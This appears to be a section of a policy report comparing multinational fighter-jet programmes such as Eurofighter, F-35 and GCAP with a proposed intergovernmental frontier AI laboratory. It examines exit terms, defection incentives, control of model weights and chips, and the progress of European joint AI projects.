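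France later tried to recruit Spain for the Rafale, in 1987 and again in 1988. By May 1988 the other three governments had signed the memorandum for full development, while Spain hesitated over its budget and over an engine factory that might have no work within a decade. German officials calculated that if Spain left, the others wouldn't have to cover its full 13 percent, partly because they would no longer need the Spanish prototypes. They worried more about the time a renegotiation would take. The partners offered Spain a side letter on its concerns and help for its industry, and Rolls-Royce later set up a joint engine company there. Spain chose their program over the Rafale and signed in November, after a six-month delay.

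### Germany tries to leave halfway

In 1992 Volker Rühe, the German defence minister, announced that Germany would not build the Eurofighter. He wanted a lighter, cheaper aircraft that reused its technology. Britain's defence secretary, Malcolm Rifkind, told Parliament in June that even considering withdrawal was inconsistent with Germany's reputation as a good European partner (Hansard, 1992). Two weeks later another minister said Germany would still honour its obligation to finish development (Hansard, 1992).

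Germany could make that distinction because the governments had signed a separate memorandum for each phase.

| Agreement | Signed | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| First memorandum | October 1986 | General principles |
| Second | November 1986 | Studies to prepare a decision on development |
| Third | May to November 1988 | Full development, up to a financial limit |
| Fourth | Mid-1990s | The revised program and the cost of a two-year delay |
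| Production memoranda | December 1997 | Production of 620 aircraft, with a cap on each country's costs |

The third memorandum left production to later arrangements, as a minister had told Parliament two years before the crisis (Hansard, 1990). Rühe could therefore refuse to buy the jet, but Germany would have had to keep paying to develop it and would have lost factory jobs. The Great Canadian Model Builders Web Page (2013), a hobby site, reproduces an encyclopedia article that blames a "punitive penalty system" created by Rühe's predecessors. The source is weak and dates the episode to 1991, but even if the article is wrong, the obligation to finish development would have worked like a penalty.

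The other partners had no good alternative either. British ministers judged that the American F-22 would cost up to three times as much, and that the F-16 and the Swedish Gripen were cheaper but much less capable. Developing a jet alone would have cost Britain £2.75 billion, compared with £1.8 billion for its share of developing the joint one, according to a 1988 estimate in Ritchie's history.

The four defence ministers settled the dispute in December 1992. They kept the main performance requirements, reviewed the equipment for possible changes, slowed development and moved the first British deliveries to 2000 (Hansard, 1993). Flight International reported that the partners were still signing the fourth memorandum, which covered the costs of this change, well after the settlement. Brown puts the cost of keeping Britain's old Jaguars and Tornados flying until the new jet was ready at £104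 million, though the divided software work caused part of that delay.

The production memoranda made it easier for governments to scale back by capping each country's liability, taking into account what it had already spent. Britain had planned to take 232 jets. In 2009 it ordered 40, which brought its total to 184, and diverted 24 of them to Saudi Arabia. The officer in charge of the program told FlightGlobal that Britain had still fulfilled its obligation. Britain had in effect promised to spend a certain amount, which bought fewer aircraft as prices rose.

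### Turkey's removal and Canada's long review

The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program in July 2019, days after Turkey began receiving Russian S-400 air defense missiles, because the system's radars might help Russia learn to detect the jet. Turkish companies made more than 900 of the F-35's parts. Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of procurement, said moving the work to other suppliers would cost $500–600 million and Turkey would lose more than $9 billion in future business. The Pentagon let Turkish firms finish contracts that ran into 2022, and the US Air Force bought eight jets built for Turkey.

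Replacing the Turkish parts cost less than 1 percent of what the United States has spent on developing the F-35. The cost was that low because the Americans controlled the design and could give another company the drawings for a Turkish part. This would be harder in a program of equals, where a departing partner may be the only one that fully understands its section of the aircraft. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion and received no jets. It later turned to the Typhoon and will be the tenth country to fly it, according to Eurofighter's *Programme News & Features* (2025).

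Canada has been an F-35 partner since the start of full development, but it has repeatedly changed its plans for buying the aircraft. Its government announced a plan to buy 65 in 2010. Justin Trudeau won the 2015 election after promising not to buy the F-35, but Canada remained a partner, so its companies could still compete for contracts. In January 2023, his government agreed to buy 88. His successor, Mark Carney, ordered a review in 2025. Buckby reports in *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets* (2026) that Canada has committed to only 16 and set no deadline for deciding on the rest. The first two arrived in October 2026, and the review continues (The Canadian Press, *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets*, 2026).

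The delay has given Saab time to make a better offer. It proposes to build the Gripen in Canada with several of the country's leading aerospace companies (Pugliese, 2026, *If Canada picks the Gripen fighter, these local firms would help Saab*). Industry sources said the government might buy both the F-35 and the Gripen and have more than 88 jets in total (Charron, 2026, *Ottawa eying larger fighter jet fleet of F-35s and Gripens*).

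For the other F-35 partners, Canada's indecision is a small problem. The 72 jets in doubt equal about 2 percent of the roughly 3,165 that the United States and its partners planned in 2003 to buy. Losing a partner would be harder on a program with three or four equal members.

### The GCAP treaty's exit terms

GCAP's founders chose a treaty rather than a memorandum of understanding, which in British practice is a political promise. A treaty binds the state under international law and goes before Parliament, so leaving should be slower and more embarrassing, but it isn't very difficult.

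The *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024) requires a partner that wants to leave to consult the others first. If it still wants to leave, it gives written notice and leaves 12 months later, unless the governments agree otherwise. It must meet its commitments until then, and its duties on outstanding costs, legal claims and secrets continue after it has left.

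The treaty sets no exit penalty. A separate, unpublished arrangement between the governments is supposed to define what a departing partner owes. At the current rate of spending, a country that gave notice would pay roughly £1 billion in its last year, and possibly more under the unpublished terms. The governments handle disputes about the treaty through consultation, with no court or arbitrator. The treaty also has no rules on who keeps the departing partner's technology or on expelling a member.

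If one government leaves, the treaty gives the other two a year to reorganize, but it probably wouldn't stop a government that was determined to go. Eurofighter's memoranda were less formal but still kept Germany paying for development. Money already spent, jobs and the lack of a better aircraft may do more to keep governments in a program than its legal form.

### When leaving is too hard

The 1962 treaty between Britain and France to build the supersonic airliner Concorde had no withdrawal clause. When a new British government wanted to cancel the project in 1964, its lawyers warned that France could sue for heavy damages, and Britain stayed in. Only the two countries' own airlines bought Concorde, and taxpayers never recovered the development cost.

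Suppose a government still has to pay 10 to finish a project that will be worth 7 to it. Staying costs it 3. If the exit penalty is 5, it will stay, even though it would be better off without the project. If its departure would cost the other partners 2, a penalty of 2 would compensate them fully, and the government would leave. A sensible penalty therefore matches the harm that a departure does to the other partners, because a higher one can trap a member in a project it should abandon.

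Money already spent has no bearing on whether leaving is worthwhile, because leaving won't bring it back. Ministers often count it anyway, since canceling means admitting that they wasted it. Chatham House notes that international prestige projects are politically hard to cancel. The FCAS fighter project, for example, dragged on for years even though no treaty bound the partners to it.

The Typhoon is a less clear case. The rules that frustrated Rühe kept alive a program that was late and expensive but produced a good aircraft, and Germany has since chosen to order more. Neither he nor his critics could have known this in 1992. An agreement that is hard to leave will protect a project from its partners' doubts, whether those doubts are temporary or justified.

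### Letting newcomers in

Canada became GCAP's first new participant on July 21, 2026, joining as an observer without promising any money. Young and colleagues report that it could join more formally later, share the development costs and perhaps order jets. Until then it receives information about the program but has no vote. Canada is also reviewing its F-35 order and considering the Gripen, and observer status keeps another option open for free.

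Full membership is much harder to get. Under the treaty, all the founders must agree before the GCAP Agency may negotiate with a candidate, and again before the candidate can join. Every member would have to ratify or accept any change to the treaty.

Lorenzo Mariani, the chief executive of Leonardo, said in June that a new partner would bring cash and know-how but warned about the timing (Kington, 2026, *Germany welcome in GCAP, but new Leonardo boss warns about timing*). He was similarly cautious about Germany in July while welcoming Canada as an observer, according to Shephard's *FIA 2026* (2026). The founders still fear that renegotiating the workshare would delay the jet.

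GCAP spends about £3 billion a year, so by rough arithmetic a fourth equal partner would pay £750 million a year if the total didn't change. Keeping the engineers on the payroll through a three-month delay would cost the same amount. A three-month dispute over workshare could therefore use up the new partner's entire first-year contribution. Over a decade, admitting the partner would still save the others money, as long as the disputes stopped.

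Germany has asked for terms but has not formally applied. When Britain raised the idea of German membership in October, Berlin called its interest "neither a decision nor a pre-decision" (Großwald, *Burnham Offers Germany a Route Into GCAP With Italy and Japan*, 2026). Italy has suggested that Germany start as an observer, explaining that it could then receive information immediately while the governments negotiated full membership (D'Urso, *Italy Backs Germany's GCAP Full Membership Ambitions*, 2026). The plan is reasonable, but it would also let the founders postpone the harder task of agreeing on full membership. Saudi Arabia has sought to join since 2023, reportedly over Japanese objections, and is still not a member.

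### What a departing AI partner takes with it

A country that leaves a fighter program halfway has some drawings and perhaps a wing factory, but it still needs years of work and a lot of money to produce an aircraft. If it leaves an AI project and takes the weights, it has a complete working model immediately.

The departing government's copy of the AI model would be outdated within months, but the training methods would be useful for longer. If that government could also hire some of the researchers, it might start a rival project or offer its knowledge to a foreign developer. The remaining members would keep their own copies of everything, so they would mainly lose the departing country's contributions, the staff who left and any data center on its territory.

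The departing partner's data center could be the biggest loss. If five countries each hosted a fifth of the chips in Leicht's budget, each would have $55–60 billion worth of them. A host that left could disconnect its chips or refuse to let them out of the country. Each site's idle chips would lose more than $1 billion in value every month during a legal dispute.

An outside power could encourage a member to leave by making it a private offer. France tried this with Spain, and Saab is trying it with Canada. Washington could offer more than France or Saab. The exemption from export controls that Leicht mentions would be very tempting after a shutdown like Fable 5's.

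### Contributions that members can't take back

Leicht thinks the coalition would need a strong commitment mechanism. He suggests that members hand over most of their money, talent and infrastructure access in advance, with no way for a defector to take them back. Members would also own shares in the laboratory and lose their initial investment if they tried to withdraw it too early.

A member gains by defecting if the outside offer and the future payments it avoids are together worth more than the shares it gives up and its access to later joint models. Suppose each member owes $100 billion. A member that defects before paying anything saves the full $100 billion, but one that has already paid $60 billion saves only $40 billion. Paying early therefore discourages defection, even though a rational government ignores money it can't recover, because it reduces what a member can save by leaving.

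The shares are a less reliable way to keep members in the coalition. They would be valuable if the laboratory was close to the frontier, but that is also when Washington would have the most reason to break up the coalition. If the laboratory fell behind, the shares and the access would both lose value, and members would have little to lose by leaving. Leicht's remedy should therefore do more to keep members from accepting a bribe to leave than to keep them from leaving because they have lost confidence in the laboratory. That may be desirable, since a failing laboratory ought to lose its funding.

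Governments can't commit everything on Leicht's list in advance. They can put cash into a joint fund, but researchers can resign, and electricity and data centers remain inside a member's borders whatever it has signed. Stricter terms would also put off cautious governments. Leicht already doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would be reliable members, and a rule that they could never get their money back would give them another reason to stay out.

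The coalition could let members leave cheaply until the project ordered its main cluster, and make them pay heavily to leave after that. France's departure suggests that an early split is tolerable, and an early chance to leave would show which governments were serious. The prepaid money could then sit in a fund that released it in stages, if a majority voted at each stage that the laboratory was still worth funding. No single member could withdraw its money, but a majority could close a bad project. GCAP's treaty is less suited to this, because any partner can leave on a year's notice while dissolving the organization requires unanimity.

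### What an exit clause should say

An AI project needs separate end dates for a departing member's payments and its access, so it can't simply copy GCAP's 12-month notice period. If the laboratory produced a new model every three months, a member that kept full access during those 12 months would receive about four more models.

| | What the departing member keeps | What it gives up or owes |
|---|---|---|
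| Weights | Models it received before giving notice, for use at home | Later models, and any right to sell or publish the weights |
| Training code and records | What it needs to run and repair its copies | New material from the day of notice |
| Data centers | Land, buildings and power connections | The chips, unless it buys them at a price agreed in advance |
| Staff | Anyone who chooses to go | Any power to recall the project's employees |
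| Money | Nothing it has already paid in | A year's contributions, its share of signed contracts and its early shares |

A clause requiring a departing member to delete its weights would be almost worthless, because nobody could prove that a government had destroyed every copy. The coalition could avoid this problem by keeping all the weights in jointly controlled centers, but members want a copy at home so that their partners can't cut them off. Letting a departing member keep an aging model is probably the better choice, provided that its duties on secrecy and safeguards continue. The member could still copy the latest training code just before giving notice, so the project should log who downloads what.

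The GCAP treaty protects the joint organization's property from requisition, confiscation and expropriation wherever it is. An AI treaty could protect the chips in shared data centers the same way. It would have to state that this protection continues after the host leaves, because GCAP's list of duties that continue after a member leaves covers costs, legal claims and secrets but not property. The host should also promise to supply power for long enough to move the work elsewhere. Even a well-written promise might fail in a serious quarrel, so no single country should host so much of the computing that the laboratory couldn't continue without it.

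The treaty's staffing rules are a poorer model. Government officials from the member countries fill most posts at the GCAP Agency, and a government could presumably call its officials home. An AI laboratory should employ its researchers directly, pay part of their salary as a bonus for staying, and guarantee them visas in the other member countries. It still couldn't prevent them from taking ideas when they left. Leicht's plan depends on hiring people who bring methods from American laboratories, so the project would have little basis for objecting if its researchers took methods elsewhere.

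The agreement should also cover expulsion, which GCAP's treaty leaves out. A member that passed model weights to a hostile government would be more dangerous than one that stopped paying. The others would need to suspend its access within hours and settle financial disputes afterward. The treaty could let members suspend access by vote but require an independent arbitrator to approve any permanent expulsion or loss of shares, so that a majority couldn't use this power to seize a partner's investment.

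## How far aircraft development resembles AI development

Multinational fighter programs are a useful guide to a joint AI laboratory only if AI development shares the features that caused those programs' problems. An appendix to "Airbus for AI" compares AI with the airliner industry of the 1960s. Much of the comparison also applies to fighters, although governments keep fighters far more secret than airliners.

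### What they have in common

Both industries have enormous fixed costs. Tan and colleagues put the cost of developing Boeing's 747 at $1–2 billion in the late 1960s, or roughly $10–20 billion in today's money. That is about what the Blueprint expects a leading AI cluster to cost in 2027 or 2028. But Boeing built the 747 for more than 50 years, while an AI developer soon has to pay for the next model. The case for sharing costs is therefore stronger in AI, but the partners have to keep agreeing to share them.

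Both products also matter to national security. During the Cold War, governments often supported airliner manufacturers for military reasons, and they see AI in much the same way. The politics of joint AI development will therefore be almost the same as those of fighter programs. Ministers will care where the work goes, who may buy the product and whether an enemy could steal it.

Few companies can do the work in either industry. In August 2025, Tan and colleagues compared OpenAI to Boeing, and Anthropic and Google to Boeing's smaller rivals. Little more than a year later, Anthropic's models are at least as good as OpenAI's, whereas Boeing stayed ahead for decades. A leader in AI is evidently easier to catch, at least for a very well-funded rival. No AI company in the middle powers has a record like Dassault's. Mistral and Cohere have never led the field, so they could not refuse to work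 under another company as credibly as Dassault did. The companies in a coalition might therefore fight less over leadership, but only because none of them would have built a leading model before.

An AI coalition would depend more on the United States than Eurofighter's partners do. Those partners build the Typhoon's airframe, engines and radar themselves, while an AI coalition would have to buy its most important component, chips, from an American company. Abecassis and colleagues concede in their notes that escaping this dependence would take a parallel investment in chipmaking, and they cite a figure of more than $500 billion over 20 years for the American effort to bring semiconductor production home. A joint model would therefore give its owners less independence than a joint fighter did, at least until another supplier makes comparable chips.

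### Where the comparison breaks down

Air forces settled what they wanted from the Typhoon in the 1980s, and some of them will fly it into the 2060s. They had to live with any mistake for decades, which helps explain why France and its neighbors fought so hard over the jet's weight. AI developers release new models every few months. A coalition that chose the wrong size of model, or neglected the Polish language, could correct the mistake in the next one, so its members would have less reason to fight over any single design.

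More frequent models also require more frequent decisions, though. Eurofighter's governments signed about half a dozen major agreements between the first memorandum and production. Suppose that each such decision has a 2 percent chance of ending in deadlock. This figure is invented, and the calculation treats decisions as independent, which real ones wouldn't be. The risk of at least one deadlock in six decisions would then be about 11 percent. A laboratory that needed its governments' approval for a new model every three months would face 40 decisions in ten years, and the risk would be about 55 percent. Governments in an AI project would therefore need to delegate more than the fighter record suggests.

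Fighters and AI models also have different customers. Only governments buy fighters, and the partner governments usually promise to buy theirs before the aircraft exists. The Typhoon was four and a half years late, but air forces were still waiting for it. A joint AI model would lack that protection, because companies and citizens can switch to another model in an afternoon. A mediocre product is therefore a greater risk to the coalition than it was to Eurofighter. Taxpayers may benefit from customers' freedom to switch, since they could see a failure in the usage figures within months instead of waiting years for an auditor's report.

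In an appendix to their brief, Tan and colleagues conclude that AI's customers are too scattered for governments to organize demand as they did for aircraft, so public support has to go mainly into chips, researchers and models. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the brief, where they ask governments to promise purchases in advance. The brief is probably right and the appendix too pessimistic, because public bodies buy enough to keep a young company in business. But the developer of a model used only by ministries would lack most of the income and feedback that commercial developers get.

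Aerospace skills belong to companies more than to individuals. An engineer who leaves BAE can't take the Warton factory along, and nobody has started a fighter company from nothing and caught up with the leaders in two years. In AI, xAI did this after Elon Musk founded it in 2023. The Blueprint bases its cost projections on xAI's Grok 3 cluster and Grok 4 training run, which it treats as the leading examples of 2025. Musk hired experienced researchers and bought a vast number of chips, without needing an agreement between governments.

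A coalition could also recruit a team instead of building around an established firm that insists on leading. This would weaken one of the main causes of the FCAS dispute. But because researchers can move, it is harder for countries to keep skills at home, which was the other reason for building fighters jointly. Fighter workshare kept people in the country because the factory was there. If a Portuguese engineer moves to Paris to join a joint AI laboratory, Portugal loses those skills. Such a laboratory might draw talent away from its smaller members even faster than American companies do, since it would be closer and have their governments' support.

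Each partner in a fighter program has to pay for its own aircraft, so Eurofighter's governments could tie each country's share of the work to its orders. An AI model can be copied for almost nothing, which removes that basis for dividing the work and tempts countries to let others pay. Suppose a joint model costs 350 and is worth 60 to each of seven countries. If all seven split the bill, each pays 50 and gains 10. But if the project plans to publish the weights, a country that stays out gets the same model for free. The other six would still gain slightly, paying about 58 each. If a second country stayed out, the remaining five would have to pay 70 each, more than the model is worth to them, and would be better off abandoning the project.

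Fighter programs lose partners to rival jets and budget cuts, but a country that leaves can't get the finished aircraft for free. If an AI coalition publishes its model's weights, a country could leave and still download the finished model. The coalition could remove this incentive to leave by sharing the weights only with members, but it would then lose some of the researchers and open-source developers who support public AI because they expect it to be open.

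### Whether other precedents fit better

The Blueprint cites CERN, Airbus, ITER, Intelsat and the Human Genome Project as precedents, but no weapons programs. It acknowledges in its notes that none is a direct precedent and that all would need major changes to move as fast as AI development. The table gives rough ratings of these projects on four points that caused trouble for fighter programs.

| Project | Partners guard secrets from one another | Needs outside customers | American rival | Core work divides by country |
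|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint frontier AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joint fighter | Yes | For exports | Yes | With difficulty |
| Airbus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CERN | No | No | Not since 1993 | Partly |
| ITER | Somewhat | No | Only recently | With difficulty |
| Intelsat | Somewhat | Yes | No, an American company ran it | Little need to |
| Human Genome Project | No | No | Yes, a private company | Yes |

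CERN, founded in 1954, has the financial arrangement the Blueprint favors. Its members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and its big machines are all at one site near Geneva. Even CERN tracks how many contracts each member's companies win and gives some preference to bidders from countries that have won too few. But CERN has no commercial secrets to protect, and it lost its main competitor in 1993, when the US Congress canceled a larger American accelerator. Physicists could also tolerate the nearly 14 years between the approval of CERN's Large Hadron Collider and its first beam, a delay that would be too long for AI users.

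The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and finished early. Laboratories in six countries, with the Americans and British doing most of the work, read different stretches of human DNA and put their results online within a day. The stretches fit together regardless of which laboratory had read them. The project is a good precedent for collecting AI training data, which can be divided in a similar way, but a poor one for the main training run because that can't be split among laboratories like this.

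Intelsat, which ran communications satellites, is better evidence for Belfield's American-led plan than for the Blueprint. When it began in 1964, the American company Comsat owned 61 percent of it and managed the system. The other members' shares grew as they used the satellites more, and by the end of the 1970s Intelsat's own staff had taken over from Comsat. Countries that join a project led by another country can evidently improve their terms later. But the United States also protected Intelsat from competition. France and Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellites in the 1970s, and the United States would launch them only if they didn't compete commercially with Intelsat. The United States could have the same kind of veto over a joint AI laboratory that needed American chips.

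ITER is the closest of the five to a fighter program. The European Union and six countries contribute mostly finished components instead of cash, partly so that their industries learn the technology. Factories in Korea and Europe make sectors of the same steel vessel, and engineers had to repair some whose edges didn't match well enough to weld. The Typhoon's flight-control computers had much the same problem. ITER's partners originally expected to start the reactor in 2016, but in 2024 they moved the start of research to 2034.

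We can't learn much about why four projects succeeded from a list of those four and one late project, because failed projects may have had the same features. The list omits Europa, Europe's first joint rocket. In the 1960s Britain built its first stage, France the second and Germany the third, under a joint organization with little authority, and the rocket never put a satellite into orbit. France paid most of the cost of its successor, Ariane, and managed the development. Ariane reached orbit on its first launch, in 1979. Many of the same countries and companies took part in both projects, so comparing them gives better evidence about the value of a clear leader than any comparison of CERN with a fighter. Some of the difference is due to Ariane's engineers having learned from Europa's failures.

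Choosing fighter programs as examples biases the conclusion the other way. Recent debate is mostly about FCAS, which collapsed in a public quarrel, and rarely about the Tornado, which Britain, Germany and Italy built together from the 1970s under rules much like the Typhoon's. They delivered nearly 1,000 Tornados. Tan and colleagues handle this problem better than the Blueprint does, because they include failures, such as the bankrupt Swedish battery maker Northvolt, alongside successes.

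Airbus matches AI on three of the four points in the table, and fighters are the next closest match. Nothing on the list resembles AI on the fourth point, speed.

### What OpenEuroLLM has delivered

Europe's joint AI projects are small, but they are direct evidence of how joint AI development works. OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of 20 universities, companies and supercomputing centers that builds open models for Europe's languages. It began work in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, about €20.6 million of it from the EU, plus time on public supercomputers. Its first model came 22 months later, on December 3, 2026, according to KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026).

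The model has about 9 billion weights and covers 35 languages, though English, mathematics and computer code make up 80 percent of its training data. OpenEuroLLM's release note, *Prelude 9B*, ranks it among the strongest of the open models tested on multilingual benchmarks. On English benchmarks, it performs about as well as other fully open models of its size. The consortium also published its code, its training logs and most of its data, which few developers do. Prelude is a base model, so it continues a piece of text but can't hold a conversation. The partners promise a conversational version within weeks.

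Prelude is tiny by frontier standards. It was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations at the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. That is about a seventieth of what Llama 3.1 needed in 2024. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer could do Prelude's training in 16 hours if each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, but the consortium had 1,024 chips on Italy's Leonardo. Switzerland, on its own, used more than 11 times as much computing by the same estimate to train Apertus, which its public laboratories released in September 2025. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

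EuroLLM, a separate project with EU support, had already released a European model of the same size as Prelude in December 2024. The two projects duplicated work, much as Europe did when it ended up with three rival fighters in the 1990s. A joint laboratory would add to the duplication unless the existing projects joined it or closed.

OpenEuroLLM has delivered the openness it promised, and it never promised a frontier model. It also benefited from other developers' openness, since Prelude closely follows the design of Qwen 3, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. As Tan and colleagues point out, a newcomer to aviation in 1965 couldn't simply copy Boeing's 707. They also doubt that consortia like this one can win customers, but nobody can test that fairly until the conversational version is out.

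### The gigafactories' slow start

The EU's AI gigafactories are a far larger project and have not yet produced anything. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, will choose the builders. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 member states have agreed to buy computing time together. Four sites are to have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The total is at least 600,000 chips, a fifth of the number in Leicht's budget.

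In October the Commission moved the deadline for bids from November 12 to December 3, 2026, after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). That may mean little, since companies often wait until the last days to bid. The next extension is more worrying. On November 5 EuroHPC moved the deadline for one of the tender's two parts to February 4, 2027, to give member states time to finish their budget procedures and commit their money, as EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains. GCAP also had to wait for Britain's defence budget in the spring. France's Alice Recoque supercomputer, which the Blueprint counted on for 2026, is late too. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) now gives 2027.

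The plan also somewhat resembles *juste retour*. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), up to seven sites are expected, in at least seven countries. One group of bidders, which includes Nokia and Telia, would spread a single gigafactory over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026). This dispersal does little harm if the sites mostly rent computing time to local users, but it would be awkward for anyone who wanted to train one very large model.

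Money and customers are the bigger problems. The headline figure is €30 billion, but the EU has firmly committed only €1 billion, which member states must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that none of this pays for construction. The EU promises to buy computing time once a site is running, worth up to 17 percent of the cost of the site's computing equipment. Private investors have to finance construction and find customers for the rest of the capacity.

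Those customers may include the large American cloud companies, and the services they run there "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty" that apply to the site. The chips will also be American, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026). Europe could therefore end up hosting American machines for American firms, which would be useful business but would not provide the independence that the Commission advertises. Before the tender, companies had said they were ready to invest more than €230 billion, according to Newswav's *Most interest in AI gigafactory builds is European, Commission says*. Those statements did not commit them to anything, and the bids will show how many companies were serious.

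### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Companies can also combine without waiting for governments. When Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha announced their partnership in April 2026, the German retailer Schwarz Group committed $600 million in future financing and agreed to lead Cohere's next funding round. Schwarz already owned a large part of Aleph Alpha (Goldman, 2026, *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*). The partnership is closer to a merger than to a consortium, because one investor would have a stake in both companies and a reason to make them work as one.

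The sum is about 14 times OpenEuroLLM's budget, and the companies don't owe Canada or Germany a fixed share of the work. But no government can count on access to what they build, and a commercial owner can sell. Combining two firms also doesn't make them a frontier developer. Cohere had already struggled to keep up with the American leaders, and seven months after the announcement the partners still have no frontier model. Mistral isn't at the frontier either, although it raised about $2 billion in a single round led by ASML in 2025, more than three times what Schwarz promised.

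These efforts have struggled mainly with too little money and uncertain demand, which are not the problems that made fighter programs notorious. The gigafactories have had two of the fighter programs' problems in milder form, national budget delays and scattered sites. None of the three efforts has had a public fight over leadership like the one between Dassault and Airbus.

That is only weak evidence that a frontier laboratory would avoid such a fight. OpenEuroLLM gives its work away, and the gigafactories' backers will share computing time but not trade secrets, so the partners in either project have little to fight over. Partners in a frontier laboratory would have hundreds of billions of dollars, valuable secret methods and the appointment of a single research lead to fight over.
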